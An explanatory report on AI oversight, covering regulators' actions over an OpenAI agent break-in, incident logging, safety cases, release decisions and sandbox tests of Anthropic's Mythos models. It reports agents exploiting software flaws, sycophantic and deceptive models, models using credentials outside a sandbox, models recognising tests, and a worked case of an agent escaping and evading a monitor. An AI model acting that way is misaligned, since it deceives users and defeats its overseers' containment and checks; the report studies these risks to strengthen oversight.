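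The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices, so it could compare what OpenAI told customers about safety with what its staff wrote internally. It can choose its own questions under a subpoena, whereas METR had to agree its questions with OpenAI.

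California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). To prove this, the state needs to show what people at OpenAI knew. The June alert, the advice not to stop the test and the reasons for resuming it on 7 July are more useful for that than the agents' transcripts. A judge could order OpenAI to produce such records under a protective order, as in the New Jersey DNA case.

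In August, before California sued, OpenAI wrote publicly that the agents' actions were unintended, that the agents had exploited previously unknown software flaws, and that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The alerts in May and June make the last claim harder to defend for the controls in place in July.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

METR relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about contact with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and denied that the dismissals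 were about safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

A company that lets staff speak to an evaluator can still legitimately object to a particular disclosure. But employees need to know the limits beforehand, or the cautious ones will say very little. An access agreement could list the subjects staff may discuss freely, name someone who can quickly approve the rest, and protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith. It should also let the evaluator speak to employees without a manager present.

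### What a reliable log would need

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically. Ideally, independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. The gaps at OpenAI suggest what those logs should contain:

- the exact time of every action, and the agent and model version that took it;
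- both the command an agent appeared to give and the command the computer actually ran, recorded by separate systems;
- messages between agents, and any restart or shutdown with its cause;
- every alert, who saw it, what they decided and why.

Companies also have to keep logs for long enough. The EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems did not apply here, but it would have been too short. Agents posted their first known message on 12 May, so under that minimum OpenAI could have deleted the log of it on 12 November, four days before California sued. A better rule would require a company, once it discovers an incident, to keep all related logs until investigations and lawsuits end. It would also set a longer minimum for ordinary test logs, since the company may not recognise the first signs of an incident for months.

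The agents under test must not be able to reach the only copy of the log. A developer could immediately send each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to existing ones. To guard against later edits by its own staff or management, the developer could also give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The code would reveal no trade secrets, but an investigator who later received the log could use it to check that the log was the original. Investigators would still need records from other organisations, such as Hugging Face, to find events the developer never logged.

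## How OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether a model is ready for release

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the July break-in and let the tests continue. A company can face a similar choice before a release, when most results look good but a few do not. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, despite some of its testers' doubts. It withdrew the update within days. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic released its most capable model in November 2026 in two forms, with different safeguards for different customers.

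### An update that passed its tests

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes. The company had run four main kinds of check before the launch:

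| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI reports no failure |
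| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process.

The trial with users was especially unlikely to expose the model's sycophancy because it judged the model by the same kind of rating used to train it. OpenAI had just added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that determine which answers a model learns to give. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model flatter them more, which then improves the model's results in the trial.

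OpenAI chose to rely on good numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its review rules. Until then, it had mostly used tests for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) to track progress, and the results did not directly block a launch. OpenAI promised that such problems could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measure or the testers' judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of small updates.

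OpenAI did not say how many doubtful testers it would take to stop a launch, so a manager who wants to release a model can still dismiss their doubts as too vague. Users could see the flattery, but outsiders know that testers had doubts beforehand only because OpenAI published them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". The automated tests missed the problem with the GPT-4o update, while people came closer to noticing it.

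### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

By August 2026 OpenAI had a more dangerous model to assess, called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the upcoming model might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's rules. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed this. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

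Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can release a model with "High" abilities only after safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" abilities needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

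OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Such faults matter more in a model with strong hacking skills, because it can do more damage when it ignores its limits.

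In early 2025, a poor result on deception would not have directly blocked a launch. If the newspaper is right, such a result helped to stop a launch in 2026, as the rules that OpenAI announced after the GPT-4o update would require. Shelving a finished model is expensive, so this is fair evidence that OpenAI takes its alignment tests seriously, although it is only one case.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month it described stricter containment and monitoring for its strongest models, and said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. These general rules do not show what OpenAI changed in this model, and the version number does not show whether GPT-6.2 is a corrected GPT-6.1 or came from a separate training run.

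The public also cannot compare the two versions, because nobody outside OpenAI can run a model it never released. Suppose GPT-6.1 deceived its testers in 8% of cases, GPT-6.2 did so in 2%, and the limit was 3%. The improvement would be reassuring if OpenAI had set the limit in advance and used the same test on both. It would mean much less if the second test was easier or if OpenAI had raised the limit from 1% in October. An outsider would need dated test records for both versions to know which had happened. The four organisations that OpenAI has invited to assess its models might be able to get those records.

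### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's progress into three stages:

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in an isolated environment.
2. **Staff use.** Employees work with the model while OpenAI tests its alignment and closely monitors its behaviour.
3. **Release.** Customers get access, with safeguards against both misuse and bad behaviour by the model itself.

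OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone has to decide to give that order.

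The review before staff use may matter more than the one before release, because a model that can write software and use company systems can cause harm while only employees have access to it. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covered models the company had released. It covered internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model might get around human oversight.

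OpenAI also wants a written safety argument, or safety case, before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers or actions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI dated 28 September, sets out early guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each increase in ability brings new complexity. By November the company was describing safety cases as part of its process, but these may still fall short of the standard expected in other industries.

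A safety case covers a system only "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The following small example, with invented figures, concerns a coding agent that a company wants to give to its staff:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim and context | For three months, 500 employees can use the agent on internal code without serious damage. |
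| First supporting claim | The agent cannot leave its isolated environment. Testers had it try 400 times, and it never got out. |
| Second supporting claim | If it did get out, a monitor would alert staff. The monitor caught 188 of 200 staged escapes. |
| Third supporting claim | Staff could stop it in time. The slowest of 50 drills took 35 seconds, and the fastest staged attack needed four minutes to do damage. |
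| Assumption | The agent behaves in tests as it does in ordinary work. |
| When the case no longer holds | The agent escapes, gets new tools or receives further training. |

Zero escapes in 400 attempts supports 95% confidence that the true escape rate is below about 0.75%. The monitor missed 12 of 200 staged escapes, or 6%. Multiplying the 0.75% upper limit by the 6% miss rate gives roughly 0.045%, or one unnoticed escape in about 2,200 attempts.

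But the multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. An agent that can escape may also know how to avoid the monitor. In the worst case, it would avoid the monitor every time it escaped, and the upper estimate would be the full 0.75%, or about one attempt in 133. A reviewer should therefore ask for a test in which the agent tries to beat both safeguards at once. Without the written argument, the reviewer might see two good scores and not notice that the company had assumed the safeguards fail independently.

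*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to both produce and share safety cases. A safety case read only within the company can still improve a decision, but colleagues who review it may share the writer's questionable assumptions.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic has responded to dangerous abilities by releasing the same model with different safeguards. It initially judged its first Mythos model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and gave access to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Fable 5, a version for everyone with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 used the same base model as Fable 5 but dropped some restrictions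 for selected partners.

The company did the same with the next pair on 9 November. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), gives these terms:

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The same | The same |
| Cybersecurity and biology | Strong safeguards | Fewer restrictions |
| Who can use it | Customers in general | Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply and qualify |

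At its launch, Fable 5 passed certain sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Samaa TV's *Claude Fable 5*. A hospital engineer with a legitimate reason to ask how attackers might exploit a flaw in the hospital's software could therefore have received a weaker answer. A security company with access to Mythos, the stronger model, could have asked it instead.

This arrangement lets defenders use abilities that would be dangerous in public hands, but a filter that is too cautious also hinders harmless users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives, or harmless requests treated as dangerous. To judge the update, an outsider would also need to know how many dangerous requests the new filter misses, because a company can easily cut false positives by blocking fewer requests of every kind.

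Filters on requests mainly protect against misuse by people. They help less if the model exceeds its instructions on its own during an ordinary task. They do nothing if someone steals the weights, so Fable's safeguards also depend on Anthropic's security.

### The tests behind a low risk rating

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour by Mythos 5.2 as low. One test put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment with gaps that a model could exploit. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

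At these rates, 1,000 scenarios would produce 31 violations for Mythos 5.2 and 390 for Mythos 5. That drop is large enough to matter, but the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be chance. The test mainly measures whether a model respects a limit it could ignore. It is a poor guide to how often a model would break out of a real sandbox, which should have fewer gaps.

A rate of 3.1% is not obviously low, since a company that gave the model 10,000 tasks with similar gaps could expect about 310 violations. Most might be harmless, such as reading a file that helps with the task, but the rate does not distinguish these from serious ones. The low rating therefore needs other support, such as good containment or evidence that the violations would seldom cause severe harm. METR had accepted a low rating for Anthropic's July models mainly because their abilities were limited, and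 that reason is weaker for a more capable successor.

Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 wrote that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The model may have broken fewer rules partly because it recognised the test. Opus 5.5's result is some evidence against this, since it broke almost as few rules and presumably mentioned being tested less often, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

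### When a model suspects a test

Developers run alignment tests to learn how a model will behave in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This could weaken a good result. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no bad behaviour. If all 1,000 are good evidence, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If they can rely only on the 40 scenarios (4%) in which the model raised no suspicion, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

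That reading of the figure is pessimistic, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it and carry on as usual. But the remaining 4% may not be representative, since they could be the shortest or simplest scenarios. It would be most useful to compare the figure with how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so almost as often there, its behaviour in tests may carry over better than the 96% suggests, though it could still behave differently once it is sure that nobody is testing it.

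More realistic tests would help, but a capable model may learn to recognise those too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) covers models' awareness of tests and other limits of fixed tests. The company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which investigators try to bring out bad behaviour. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 interviews with experts, also treats audits before deployment as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring and investigating incidents.

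OpenAI's period of staff use could therefore provide evidence that a laboratory test cannot. Employees give the model real work, and the company can compare the model's behavior on that work with its behavior in tests before deciding on a public release. A large difference would be a good reason to delay. However, employees and company systems bear the risk first.

### The British test that Anthropic declined

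The UK institute could examine Mythos 5.2 only because Anthropic gave it access, which the company has not always done. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, which Ruberry does not name. The refusal raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

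It apparently did not end the relationship, since the institute later tested the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) that the institute works closely with Anthropic and other developers and still tests leading models before release, though this does not mean it tests all of them.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes testing before and after deployment, and says developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The arrangement works well while a company wants the help, but one that expects an awkward finding or is in a hurry can withhold its model from the institute.

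Both companies say they want a larger role for governments. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in late November for legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing. Anthropic declined the test in September, which a compulsory system would not have allowed.

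### What Anthropic has delayed

Amodei's essay also led to reports that Anthropic had paused a release. Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026) had a similar headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but reports in the article that the company pushed back training. The written question that Elmore answered also referred to a paused release, and he neither confirmed nor corrected that description.

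In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic was therefore not holding back a finished model, though the later start will probably delay the next model's release. Anthropic's existing models stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

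Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights before it began. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is not satisfactory. In the passage on the delay, Amodei does not define the higher standard the company has to meet, so outsiders will find it hard to judge in January whether Anthropic has met it.

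Nolan gives other signs of how serious the company is. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Two weeks is enough to repeat some tests, but shorter than the 20 business days that the European code treats as appropriate for most outside evaluations.

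If a company delays before pretraining rather than after, it can improve its security while it has no dangerous new model on its computers. But it can't test the model yet, so it will still need to make a separate decision before staff or customers use it.

### Who can overrule a release

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes a different process at Anthropic, where high-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to choose some of the company's directors. At both companies, the people who assess the risk can therefore object, but more senior people decide how to respond.

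No outside tester can veto a release by either company. The European Commission can block a release in urgent cases, but it does not approve each model in advance, and neither do California and the UK. Governments mostly depend on the companies' decisions until something goes wrong.

Some outsiders see a model before the company decides whether to release it. The UK institute had a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's embedded assessors can study alignment, safeguards and monitoring while development continues. Fewer outsiders see both the final mitigations and the company's argument that they are enough. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports after the company had reached its conclusions, and most researchers first encounter the safeguards when they use the released product.

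A developer could give outside testers the final version of the model and the draft safety case a few days before deciding whether to release it. If the developer released the model despite an objection, it would record the objection, its reply and the name of the person who decided. Under this practice, OpenAI would have had to explain in writing in April 2025 why it gave users' ratings more weight than its own testers' doubts.
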